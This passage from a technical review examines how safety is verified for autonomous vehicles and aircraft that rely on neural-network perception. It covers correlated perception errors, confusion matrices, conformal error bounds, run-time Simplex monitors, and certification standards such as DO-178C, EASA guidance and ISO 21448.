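| 0.5 | 0.025 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.002 |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The confusion matrix is the same in every row, but the car would practically never crash if misses were independent and would crash in one approach out of 500 with q = 0.9.

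Correlation between perception errors can reduce the risk of system failure. If a single false alarm is enough to stop the car, and one frame in a thousand contains a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 1,000 frames is 63 per cent when the frames are independent and 0.1 per cent when the false alarms are fully correlated. Assuming independence can overestimate or underestimate the risk, so engineers have to check its effect on each property.

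The independence assumption clearly favours the TaxiNet guard. If the guard rejects each new image independently with probability 17.9 per cent, the chance of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But if a shadow on the taxiway caused the first rejection, the shadow will still be there in the next image. If all rejections had such lasting causes, the system would abort almost 18 per cent of the time.

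A Markov chain can represent correlation if its state includes the cause, such as the lighting or whether the network missed the obstacle in the previous frame. Engineers then need video to estimate the transition probabilities, because they cannot estimate q from shuffled single images.

### Choosing which errors to count

Standard detection scores come from the same counts as a confusion matrix. Recall is the share of pedestrians that the network detects, and precision is the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct. Neither depends on what the car does with the label.

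*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter that combines papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray from 2021 and 2023, considers a car approaching a crosswalk on a road divided into one-metre cells. The car must stop in the last cell before the crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting, but not if there is another object or nothing, and it must never stop in an earlier cell. The chapter expresses these rules in linear temporal logic, which resembles STL but has no numerical time limits or margins. At every step, the car chooses its speed according to the latest label.

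Developers of self-driving cars often favour high recall, because missing a pedestrian seems to be the worst mistake. Badithela and colleagues show that this can make the car less likely to satisfy its specification. Their formula for constructing a confusion matrix from precision and recall gives the following results for two invented detectors:

| Precision | Recall | Pedestrians missed | Other objects mistaken for a pedestrian |
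|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 1% | 21% |

If the car makes five independent observations of a non-pedestrian object at the crosswalk, the first detector has a 20 per cent chance of reporting a pedestrian at least once, and the second has a 70 per cent chance. Whether a false report makes the car stop in the wrong place depends on its controller.

The specification may have a loophole. The rule for pedestrians applies only when the car is in the last cell, so if the model lets a car move several cells in one step, a car that skips this cell would satisfy the rule without stopping. The software may exclude this case, since the charts in the chapter show the probability that the car stops.

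Badithela and colleagues measured the errors of PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar data, on 6,019 scans from the nuScenes driving dataset. They made a separate confusion matrix for each ten-metre distance range, so the chain can use different error rates as the car approaches. Distance made little difference for pedestrians. PointPillars recognised 64 per cent of them within 10 m, 66 per cent from 11 to 20 m, 62 per cent from 21 to 30 m and 60 per cent from 31 to 40 m. Most misses must therefore have other causes. For example, a parked car that hides part of a pedestrian will usually still hide her in the next frame.

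The second change concerns what the matrix counts. To decide whether to stop for a group of five people, the car only needs to know that at least one pedestrian is there. Badithela and colleagues therefore replace the labels of individual objects with propositions from the controller's logic, such as "there is a pedestrian". For distances up to 10 m, their counts give:

| What counts as one case | Cases | Correct |
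|---|---|---|
| Each pedestrian | 2,907 | 64% |
| Everything in the distance range, if only pedestrians are present | 520 | 72% |
| Everything in one car-sized patch of that range, if only pedestrians are present | 1,004 | 65% |

The second row overstates the network's performance. Lidar covers all directions, so this row counts a detection of someone behind the car even if the network misses the person on the crosswalk. The third row avoids most of this problem by dividing the range into patches about 2.5 m wide. In the crosswalk example, the probability of stopping correctly was highest with the second kind of matrix. The network was the same for all three, so the difference came entirely from the counting method.

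All these probabilities were far too low for systems that people often expect to fail in at most one run in a million or even a billion. Badithela and colleagues attribute this to the network using only lidar and to their model not tracking objects from frame to frame. A real car that missed a pedestrian in one frame would remember them from earlier frames, so they expect tracking to improve the results. But their model also treats successive looks at the same pedestrian as independent. This makes long series of misses seem too rare and so raises the estimated probabilities, whereas leaving out tracking lowers them.

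The calculation also works in reverse, from a desired probability of safety to a detection rate. In one example, the car must behave correctly towards a pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk, from 1 to 10 units. Simulations of the controller showed that this probability is at least 1.58·TP − 0.622, where TP is the share of pedestrians the network detects and is at least 0.6. It follows that

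TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d

The network must detect about 96 per cent of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and 71 per cent at a distance of 5. These numbers illustrate the method but would not suit a real car, because the required probability of correct behaviour at a distance of 10 is zero. The straight-line bound is also loose, since it guarantees correct behaviour with a probability of only 95.8 per cent even for a network that detects every pedestrian.

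### Bright and dark taxiways

Lighting affects many frames in a row, so it is an obvious cause of correlated errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides Boeing's TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. Heading accuracy was 91 per cent on the bright images and 54 per cent on the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead in the dark, TaxiNet output a left heading 621 times and the correct heading 499 times. In bright light, it output a left heading 44 times and the correct one 964 times.

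They built one Markov chain for each lighting condition and kept the condition fixed for 20 steps at a time. Their matrices also treat position and heading as a joint estimate, whereas Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed that errors in the two were independent. The following table gives the probability of failure over 40 steps. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, with a probability of at least 90 per cent, and the remaining probability falls on the worst possible starting states.

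| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Lighting drawn again at every step | Lighting drawn again at every step | 30.7% |

The last row gives the risk calculated from a single matrix for all the images. The heading accuracies imply that about 43 per cent of the images are bright. If 43 per cent of all 40-step runs were entirely bright and the rest entirely dark, the average risk would be at most about 33 per cent, close to the 30.7 per cent in the table. Ignoring the persistence of the lighting hardly changes the average in this case. But the average does not show that the system fails about 18 times as often in the dark as in bright light, which matters to anyone deciding when the aircraft may use it.

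Often nobody knows in advance how the lighting will change. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the starting states with two features. From any start that meets the condition, the probability of failing during one 20-step period is at most ε, and the runs that do not fail meet the condition again at the end. The probability of failing during k periods, in any order of bright and dark, is then at most

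1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

In bright light only, ε can be as low as 0.01, so the bound for 50 periods is 39.5 per cent. With any mixture of bright and dark, Watson and colleagues found a condition with ε = 0.306, and the bound for just five periods is 84 per cent. They warn that the models are highly simplified and that readers should treat the error probabilities with caution. Within each lighting condition, images are still drawn independently, so in the model a tyre mark that causes TaxiNet to err in one frame does not make an error in the next more likely.

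### Intervals instead of single probabilities

The error rates in a confusion matrix are estimates from a limited number of images. If a network misses 10 of 100 obstacles, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from 4.9 to 17.6 per cent. The true rate is also uncertain when no errors are observed. TaxiNet never misclassified a left heading as a right one in 2,101 images, but a true error rate of 0.14 per cent would still give that result about one time in 20.

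Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but they left out errors that never appeared in the data. Within a two-hour limit, they could calculate the intervals over only three control steps, the fewest in which the aircraft can leave the taxiway. Calculating single probabilities instead of intervals took less than a tenth of a second for nearly ten times as many steps.

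An interval Markov decision process gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of one number, and the model checker uses the worst values in these ranges. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a car with automatic emergency braking. It also addresses the error introduced by grouping different distances into one state. Suppose a network detects 99 per cent of obstacles at 20 m and 80 per cent at 30 m. A model that treats everything from 20 to 30 m as one state with a detection rate of 90 per cent overestimates detection at 30 m, and more data would not remove this error. The paper uses logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a probability curve, to estimate how the detection rate varies within each state, and widens the intervals accordingly.

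They prove that, with high probability, the result does not overstate the car's safety. Their models were conservative in tests with an artificial detector and with the YOLO11 network in the CARLA simulator, while simpler models were not.

Wider intervals do not account for correlation between misses. In the example with 10 misses out of 100, the upper end of the interval gives a probability of 0.176³ = 0.0055 for three misses in a row. This is more than five times the original estimate of 0.001, but far below the 0.1 that would apply if the misses were fully correlated. After a first miss, the chance of a second may be 90 per cent, well outside the interval.

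### Checking the model in a new environment

The intervals describe the environment in which engineers collected the data. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, combine the safety calculation with a check on whether the intervals still fit a new environment. Their method has three steps:

1. Build an interval model from data. With a confidence of 1 − α, it contains the behaviour of the real system.
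2. Use a model checker to show that the system is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β in this model.
3. Collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the true error rates there lie within the model's intervals.

The result is a lower bound on the probability that a run is safe, held with a given level of confidence. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, for example, the first two steps give 95 per cent confidence, based on the data, that at least 80 per cent of runs are safe. In a new environment, the confidence is 1 − γ instead.

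In the first experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. The model checker proved a success probability of at least 69 per cent from the farthest starting point and 84 per cent from the nearest. The true rate was probably much higher, because in tests without any change of environment the agent succeeded in every run. The bound also depends heavily on the size of the grid cells. In a separate comparison, halving their side length raised it from 3.6 to 99.98 per cent. A low bound may therefore result more from how the system was modelled than from the system itself.

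The check separated unchanged environments, where 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78, from ten shifted ones, where it was zero. But these shifts were large, and the agent's success rate had already fallen to 51 per cent or less. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they could not determine whether those environments lay outside the model, so the experiment does not show whether the check would detect a moderate change.

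In the second experiment, a car in a valley must gather speed to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from noisy images. The proved success probability was 99.91 per cent, but the two starting states that Peper and colleagues mention are easy. In one, the car is already moving at top speed and needs only about four of the 200 permitted steps to reach the goal.

The statistical guarantee is weaker than it appears from the formulas. The reported values of 1 − γ are medians over all cells of the grid, so the model may fit poorly in up to half of them. Peper and colleagues chose the median so that cells with few data points would not dominate, but their theorem uses the lowest value. Even the lowest value is too high if the model has to fit every cell at once. If the model fits each of two independent cells with probability 0.9, it fits both with probability 0.81, and the grids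 have hundreds of cells. The confidence 1 − α has a similar problem, because the published algorithm corrects for the number of possible estimates within a cell but not for the number of cells.

The model resamples the environment's effect on the image at every step. This matches the second experiment, which added new random noise to each image, but it would not match a road where fog lasts for an hour.

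### Conformal error bounds

Conformal prediction uses a network's measured errors to bound its error on a new input, without assuming anything about how the network works. Suppose engineers have 99 images with known distances to an obstacle. They calculate the network's error on each image and take the 90th smallest, say 1.8 m. If the next image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The error is therefore at most 1.8 m with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

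A single bound for all distances would be too loose near the obstacle, where errors are usually smaller. Engineers can instead divide each error by the true distance before sorting. If the 90th smallest value is 0.06, the bound is 6 per cent of the distance, or 0.6 m at 10 m and 3 m at 50 m. This distance-dependent bound has the form of a perception contract.

The 90 per cent is an average over all states. If one image in ten shows an obstacle closer than 10 m, the bound could fail on all of these and hold on all the others. Calibrating each range of distances separately prevents this, but each range then needs enough images.

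The guarantee also covers only one new image, while a car may take 100 during an approach. The probability that the error exceeds the bound on at least one image is at most the sum of the probabilities for each image, whether or not the errors are correlated. For 99 per cent confidence over the approach, the probability of exceeding the bound can be only 0.0001 per image, which requires at least 9,999 calibration images. These cannot be consecutive frames from a few drives, because such frames resemble one another far more than they resemble the frames of a new drive.

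Calibrating on whole runs handles correlation better. Engineers record 99 independent approaches, find the largest relative error in each, and use the 90th smallest of these 99 values as a bound. With a probability of at least 90 per cent, the error in every frame of a new approach stays within this bound, however strongly the errors are correlated. If engineers can prove that the car is safe whenever the errors stay within the bound, the car is safe in at least 90 per cent of approaches on average.

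This method requires a lot of data, because each run provides only one number. To bring the probability of exceeding the bound down to one in a million, engineers would need at least 999,999 recorded runs. The runs must also come from the system they want to certify. If they change the controller to make the car safer, the car will approach obstacles differently and its camera will record different images, so they have to record the runs again.

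## Assumptions, run-time monitoring and certification

A conformal error bound holds only if the next approach is drawn from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Every other system-level result also depends on assumptions, many of them about the brakes, the weather or other road users rather than the network.

### What a system-level proof assumes

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, treat assumptions as the link between a proof about a model and a claim about the real system:

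if the model satisfies the guarantee and the assumptions hold, then the real system satisfies the guarantee in its environment

If an assumption is false, the car may still be safe, but the proof no longer gives anyone a reason to think so. The colour version of the braking benchmark involves at least these assumptions:

| Subject | Assumption | A case outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle dynamics | Full braking always slows the car by 7.93 m/s² | Worn brakes or a wet road |
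| Behaviour of others | The obstacle stands still | A cyclist riding towards the car |
| Sensor and scene | The world model's images can lead to every command that real images could | Dirt on the lens |
| Timing | An image arrives every 0.05 seconds and the command takes effect at once | An overloaded computer that skips frames |
| Starting states | The car starts at most 60 m away and at most at 30 m/s | A car doing 35 m/s |
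| Operational design domain | The sun's height varies, but there is no rain or fog | A foggy morning |

Several assumptions can fail together. In the model, a car doing 20 m/s stops within about 26 m at full braking. Suppose that on a real wet road the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late and then slow the car at only 5 m/s². The car then needs 44 m to stop. If it starts 30 m from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s, even if the network makes no mistake.

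To find out which assumptions researchers actually state, Li and colleagues collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on run-time assurance. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand. Each assumption received one or more of 14 tags, which they grouped into four categories:

| Category | Share of tags | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
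| Modelling | 53.8% | How the model simplifies the system, how faithful it is, properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Other agents, human behaviour, faults, outside tools such as simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | Physics, actuators, starting states, timing |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensing and perception |

Safety was the most common guarantee, at 27 per cent. Yet the assumptions behind safety guarantees concerned perception less often than those behind performance or feasibility guarantees. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare throughout.

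These figures do not prove that the papers left out necessary assumptions. A paper about a controller with no camera need not mention perception, and the researchers acknowledge that their search terms probably under-represent work on perception. They also warn that their broadest tag, for how a model simplifies the system, may have absorbed assumptions about sensors and networks. That tag accounts for 35.5 per cent of the total.

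They advise stating the conditions on sensing and perception explicitly and showing how the result changes when these conditions become stricter or looser. They cite a proof by Yang and Ozay that holds if at most k of any m successive measurements are missing. With k = 2 and m = 10, for example, an engineer could check the condition against a vehicle's logs, which would be impossible for an assumption such as "the sensor is reliable".

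For probabilistic results, Li and colleagues recommend reporting the probability that the collected data are misleading separately from the probability that a single run fails. Peper and colleagues do this with α and β.

### From the simulator to the test track

Simulation alone cannot show whether a simulator is realistic. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim et al., 2020) therefore repeated simulated tests with a real car at a test facility in California.

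The car, a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5 driving software, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated partway and walked on. On the track, a motor pulled a dummy on a platform across the road. The simulator contained a detailed copy of the junction. Each test had three parameters: how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The property was G(dist > 2.5), where dist is the distance in metres between the centres of the car and the pedestrian.

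About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated tests violated the property. The researchers selected seven tests for the track and ran each of them several times:

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and surrounded by safe tests | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the runs predicted to be unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were unsafe on the track, and of those predicted to be safe, 93.3 per cent were safe. If the simulator had no predictive value and the 23 runs were independent, a result at least this favourable to it would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing tests, which matters because track testing takes a lot of staff time. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half a day for about 25 runs.

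The simulator was much worse at predicting individual runs. In one test, the minimum distance between the car and the dummy was 5.85 m in simulation but 1.94 m on the track. In five track runs of another test, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m.

Some of the mismatch came from the track equipment. The platform could not start automatically after a set delay, so a person started it by hand when a countdown ended. To remove this source of error, the researchers used recordings of four track runs to correct the simulation parameters to match what had happened, then simulated each run five times. At the worst point, the real and simulated paths of the car still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, in a measure that combines errors in position and timing. A small enough bound on this measure would let engineers transfer a temporal-logic guarantee from the simulator to the road, but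 a bound of 5 m is too large for a property about a distance of 2.5 m.

The researchers list several possible reasons for the remaining gap. The real junction sloped slightly uphill, which the simulator may have modelled badly. The simulated lidar returned fewer points than the real one, the simulated camera images were artificial, and Apollo ran on a different computer. The five repeats of each simulation also differed even though the simulator was deterministic, so some of the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The repeated CARLA runs described earlier show that this problem persisted in 2026.

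Perception caused only one of the six unsafe runs, but that was the one in which the car hit the dummy. Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other runs, the planning software switched back and forth between yielding and overtaking. In the remaining unsafe run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. A proof about the perception network could not have prevented these five unsafe runs.

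The collision also exposed a weakness in the property. It happened at a distance of 2.06 m between centres, while two other runs reached 1.58 m and 1.94 m without contact. The car extends 2.1 m from its centre to its front bumper but only 0.95 m to its side, so this distance is a poor measure of how close the car came to hitting someone.

The study covers a single scenario with software from January 2019. It shows that a simulator can help find real failures, but the percentages would probably differ for another car, scenario or simulator.

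### Handing over control

Engineers can also check some assumptions while the system is running and change its behaviour when one fails. This is called run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may depend on a perception network, normally runs the system. If a monitor detects danger, it switches control to a simpler safe controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally developed the design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers during operation.

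*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller does not have to do everything the advanced one does. A car's safe controller might only be able to brake, but the monitor then has to switch to it while braking is still enough to keep the car safe.

Suppose the safe controller brakes at 5 m/s² and the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle 20 times a second. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 m to stop and travels 1 m between checks. The monitor must hand over control at the first check that finds a stationary obstacle less than 41 m away, because by the next check the distance could be less than 40 m. The margin would have to be larger if the car might be accelerating or the brakes respond late. For more complicated vehicles, the monitor can compute the reachable set for the next few moments while the vehicle is operating,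 provided the computation finishes in time.

If the safe controller works, the monitor switches in time and the monitor's information is correct, the car is safe whatever the perception network outputs, so nobody has to specify correct perception or prove anything about the network. The difficulty moves to the monitor and the safe controller, and the switching rule has to be worked out for each system.

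The safe fallback controller usually needs its own proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof, so designers can use a fallback that is hard to verify in advance. In one of its case studies, neural networks prevent collisions among F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands.

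A monitor can detect a problem but cannot determine how the system should respond. In an example from Leahy and colleagues, a monitor detects that a vehicle's brakes have become weaker. The vehicle could brake earlier from then on, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Engineers have to identify and verify the right response separately.

### Monitors for the taxiing aircraft

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, learned a monitor for TaxiNet from 500 simulated runs. The aircraft was required to come within 2.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. Because a monitor must give the safe controller time to act, the researchers skipped the five time steps after each moment of a run and labelled the moment safe if the requirement held in at least eight of the next ten. An algorithm then fitted a decision tree to predict this label.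 The researchers adjusted the tree to miss fewer dangerous situations, accepting more false alarms.

The first monitor used only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and heading. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. Its inputs did not include skid marks, however, and the aircraft still left the runway in many runs near the 1,000-foot markers, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the centreline.

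The second monitor handed control to the safe controller after ten time steps on a skid-marked stretch. The safe controller steered the aircraft back to the centre, and the monitor returned control to TaxiNet once the stretch ended. The earlier falsification study had dropped a tyre mark from its parameters because the mark seemed to have almost no effect. Mistakes about which conditions matter can therefore carry over into a monitor learned from simulations.

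The 500 runs also covered few of the possible conditions. Torfah and colleagues describe a coarse division into 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 levels of rain and 8 starting positions, which gives 3,072 combinations. Each run has one combination, so 500 runs cover at most 16 per cent of them.

They report no rates of missed failures or false alarms for the two monitors, so the experiment shows how to build a monitor but not how much safer it makes the aircraft. The safe controller was a simple program standing in for a human pilot. A real pilot might need several seconds to take over, or might not be watching, like the operator in Tempe.

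For a demonstration in the same DARPA programme, Collins Aerospace used monitors that estimate the aircraft's position independently of the network. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes one based on GPS, one that finds the centreline with conventional image processing, and one based on inertial sensors. Software selects the estimate with the highest confidence and commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated the selection and command software from formal specifications, together with a proof that it is correct.

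To provoke failures, Cofer and colleagues trained a network only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe, but the paper gives no failure rates.

The GPS monitor calculates the sideways position by adding up velocity measurements, so small errors accumulate. If the sideways velocity is wrong by 0.02 m/s, the position is wrong by 1.2 m after a minute, which is most of the 1.5 m that Boeing allowed. The system corrects this drift with the position from image processing. If skid marks, for example, make that position wrong, the GPS monitor starts again from the wrong place.

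### Monitors that rely on perception

An aircraft can use GPS and a map to find the runway, but no map shows where a pedestrian is standing. A monitor that checks for missed obstacles therefore needs its own perception, which seems to bring back the original problem of verifying perception.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by giving the monitor an easier task. To avoid a collision, a car has to detect that something is in its path but doesn't have to identify it. The monitor uses a conventional geometric algorithm that separates lidar points on the ground from points on objects and groups the object points into obstacles. If the neural network has missed an obstacle that the car might hit, the system takes corrective action.

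People can analyse this algorithm because they wrote its rules. The researchers derive conditions under which it always detects an obstacle, and illustrate them with a formula of the form

y ≥ ax + b

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the lidar. Suppose that a = 0.005 and b = 0.1 m (invented values). The algorithm then detects every obstacle at least 50 cm high within 80 m. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within 80 m from 28 m/s, if it reacts at once. For obstacles of 20 cm, the range falls to 20 m and the safe speed to 14 m/s.

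The formula is a component-level specification of perception that is both precise and relevant to safety. Engineers can write it because height and distance are physical quantities and "obstacle" here means any object of sufficient size. This does not help them specify the neural network's own task, which includes telling pedestrians from cyclists and predicting where they will go.

The guarantee holds only if data passes between the parts of the system on time and without loss, and the lidar operates under conditions for which the analysis is valid. The monitor also covers only obstacles that the network misses entirely. Bansal and colleagues list a fatal crash, evidently the one in Tempe, in which changes in a pedestrian's classification led the system to ignore her. But according to the NTSB, Uber's system tracked an object there until the impact, so a monitor that checked only whether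 the network had reported an object might have found nothing wrong.

A monitor that ignores an object's type also causes false alarms, since it may treat a large plastic bag as an obstacle. If the monitor brakes too often, its designers will be tempted to delay its response, as Uber did.

A monitor could use a second neural network instead, but that network would need to fail in different situations from the first. If each network misses one pedestrian in 100 and the misses are independent, they both miss only one pedestrian in 10,000. But if both miss the same pedestrians, because fog hides them from the same camera, the second network doesn't catch any that the first one misses.

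### When the network or the vehicle changes

A manufacturer that retrained the network or fitted weaker brakes would have to repeat the whole closed-loop analysis, which took 1,043 GPU-hours for the grey braking benchmark. Carmakers may change software several times a year and sell the same software in several car models, so the repeated analyses could take a lot of computing time.

A supplier that sells a perception network to three carmakers cannot prove that their cars are safe, because it doesn't know their brakes and controllers. A local robustness proof would remain valid in every car but would not show whether any of the cars will stop in time.

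A perception contract lets a supplier and a carmaker divide the verification work. Suppose the supplier shows that its camera network estimates distance to within 1.5 m in stated conditions. A carmaker whose control loop tolerates errors of 2 m can use the network. Another carmaker, whose car has weaker brakes and tolerates only 1 m, has to change the car or find a better network. If the supplier retrains the network, it only has to check the 1.5 m bound again. Road-vehicle engineers already work this way with ordinary components under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics. A supplier can develop a part against assumed requirements, and the carmaker later checks that the assumptions fit the car. For a camera network, the weak point is still the evidence that the bound holds on real images.

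Run-time assurance can further reduce the work needed after a change. Cofer describes this as an aim of ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft with complex functions. If regulators accept the monitor and the safe controller, developers could improve the complex function without having the whole aircraft certified again.

This works only if the monitor does not depend on the particular network. A monitor that checks whether the aircraft is close to the runway's edge remains valid after retraining, but the one that Torfah and colleagues learned does not, because it predicts when one version of TaxiNet will fail. If retraining fixes the problem with shadows, the old monitor will still hand over control on clear afternoons, and it may miss new failures at other times. A change to the vehicle can affect either kind of monitor, since heavier loads or weaker brakes require an earlier handover.

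The environment can change too, even if the developers don't change the system. Leahy and colleagues suggest that an autonomous system should recognise when such changes have weakened its original verification and warn its users. A more ambitious system would run new tests and update its own verification, but then someone would have to verify the software that does this.

### What certification requires

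Aviation's usual rules for software are hard to apply to a neural network. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers must show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. They test each requirement and measure which code the tests exercise, because code that no test reaches may contain an unintended function. As Cofer notes, nothing in a neural network's code can be traced to a requirement in this way, so code coverage reveals little about unintended behaviour. NASA and the US aviation regulator have therefore sought research into alternatives. One resulting report, *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, applies a run-time monitor to a design for an electric aircraft that takes off vertically.

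Europe is still preparing its rules for machine learning in aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a first proposal for detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its guidance on machine learning in June 2026, according to its September 2026 summary for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026). *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, but EASA's summary mentions only the first proposal.

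EASA acknowledges that developers may not be able to fully describe a learned component's behaviour by breaking down the system's requirements. It asks for evidence about both the component and the system. For the component, developers must explain how they selected and labelled the data, why the data are representative, and how they checked that the model performs well enough, generalizes to new data and is robust. For the system, they must define its function and the limits of its operational domain, assess the risks in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and plan how to detect problems after deployment.

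They must also show that any human role is realistic, since EASA does not accept the mere presence of a person as a safeguard. The amount of evidence required depends on the risk and on how much the aircraft relies on the system. Researchers have begun to work towards these objectives. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) extends a NASA analysis tool to support these objectives for a neural network that uses camera images to keep an uncrewed aircraft on the runway's centreline.

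EASA asks about robustness, so component-level evidence still has a place in certification as part of a larger argument. Other standards divide the evidence similarly. SAE and EUROCAE, which publish many of aviation's technical standards, set up a joint committee to write a development standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that cannot see against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for components that use AI, and UN Regulation No. 157 sets binding requirements for automated lane keeping.

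| Document | Component | System |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance | Representative data, performance, generalization, robustness | Function and operational domain, risk assessment, human role, monitoring in service |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | A controlled process for data, training and implementation | Requirements and an operational domain for the component to meet |
| ISO 21448 | Weaknesses of sensors and algorithms, and the conditions that trigger them | Acceptable remaining risk in known and unknown scenarios |
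| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the AI component, and evidence about its data and errors | The hazards that these errors could cause in the vehicle |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | A minimum detection range for the sensors | No collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable |

A component requirement may make sense only for a particular system. For example, the first version of the UN regulation, which limited cars to 60 km/h, required sensors to detect objects at least 46 m ahead. A car that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 46 m to stop from that speed. At 130 km/h, the same braking would take more than 200 m, so a sensor that only just met the requirement would detect the obstacle far too late.
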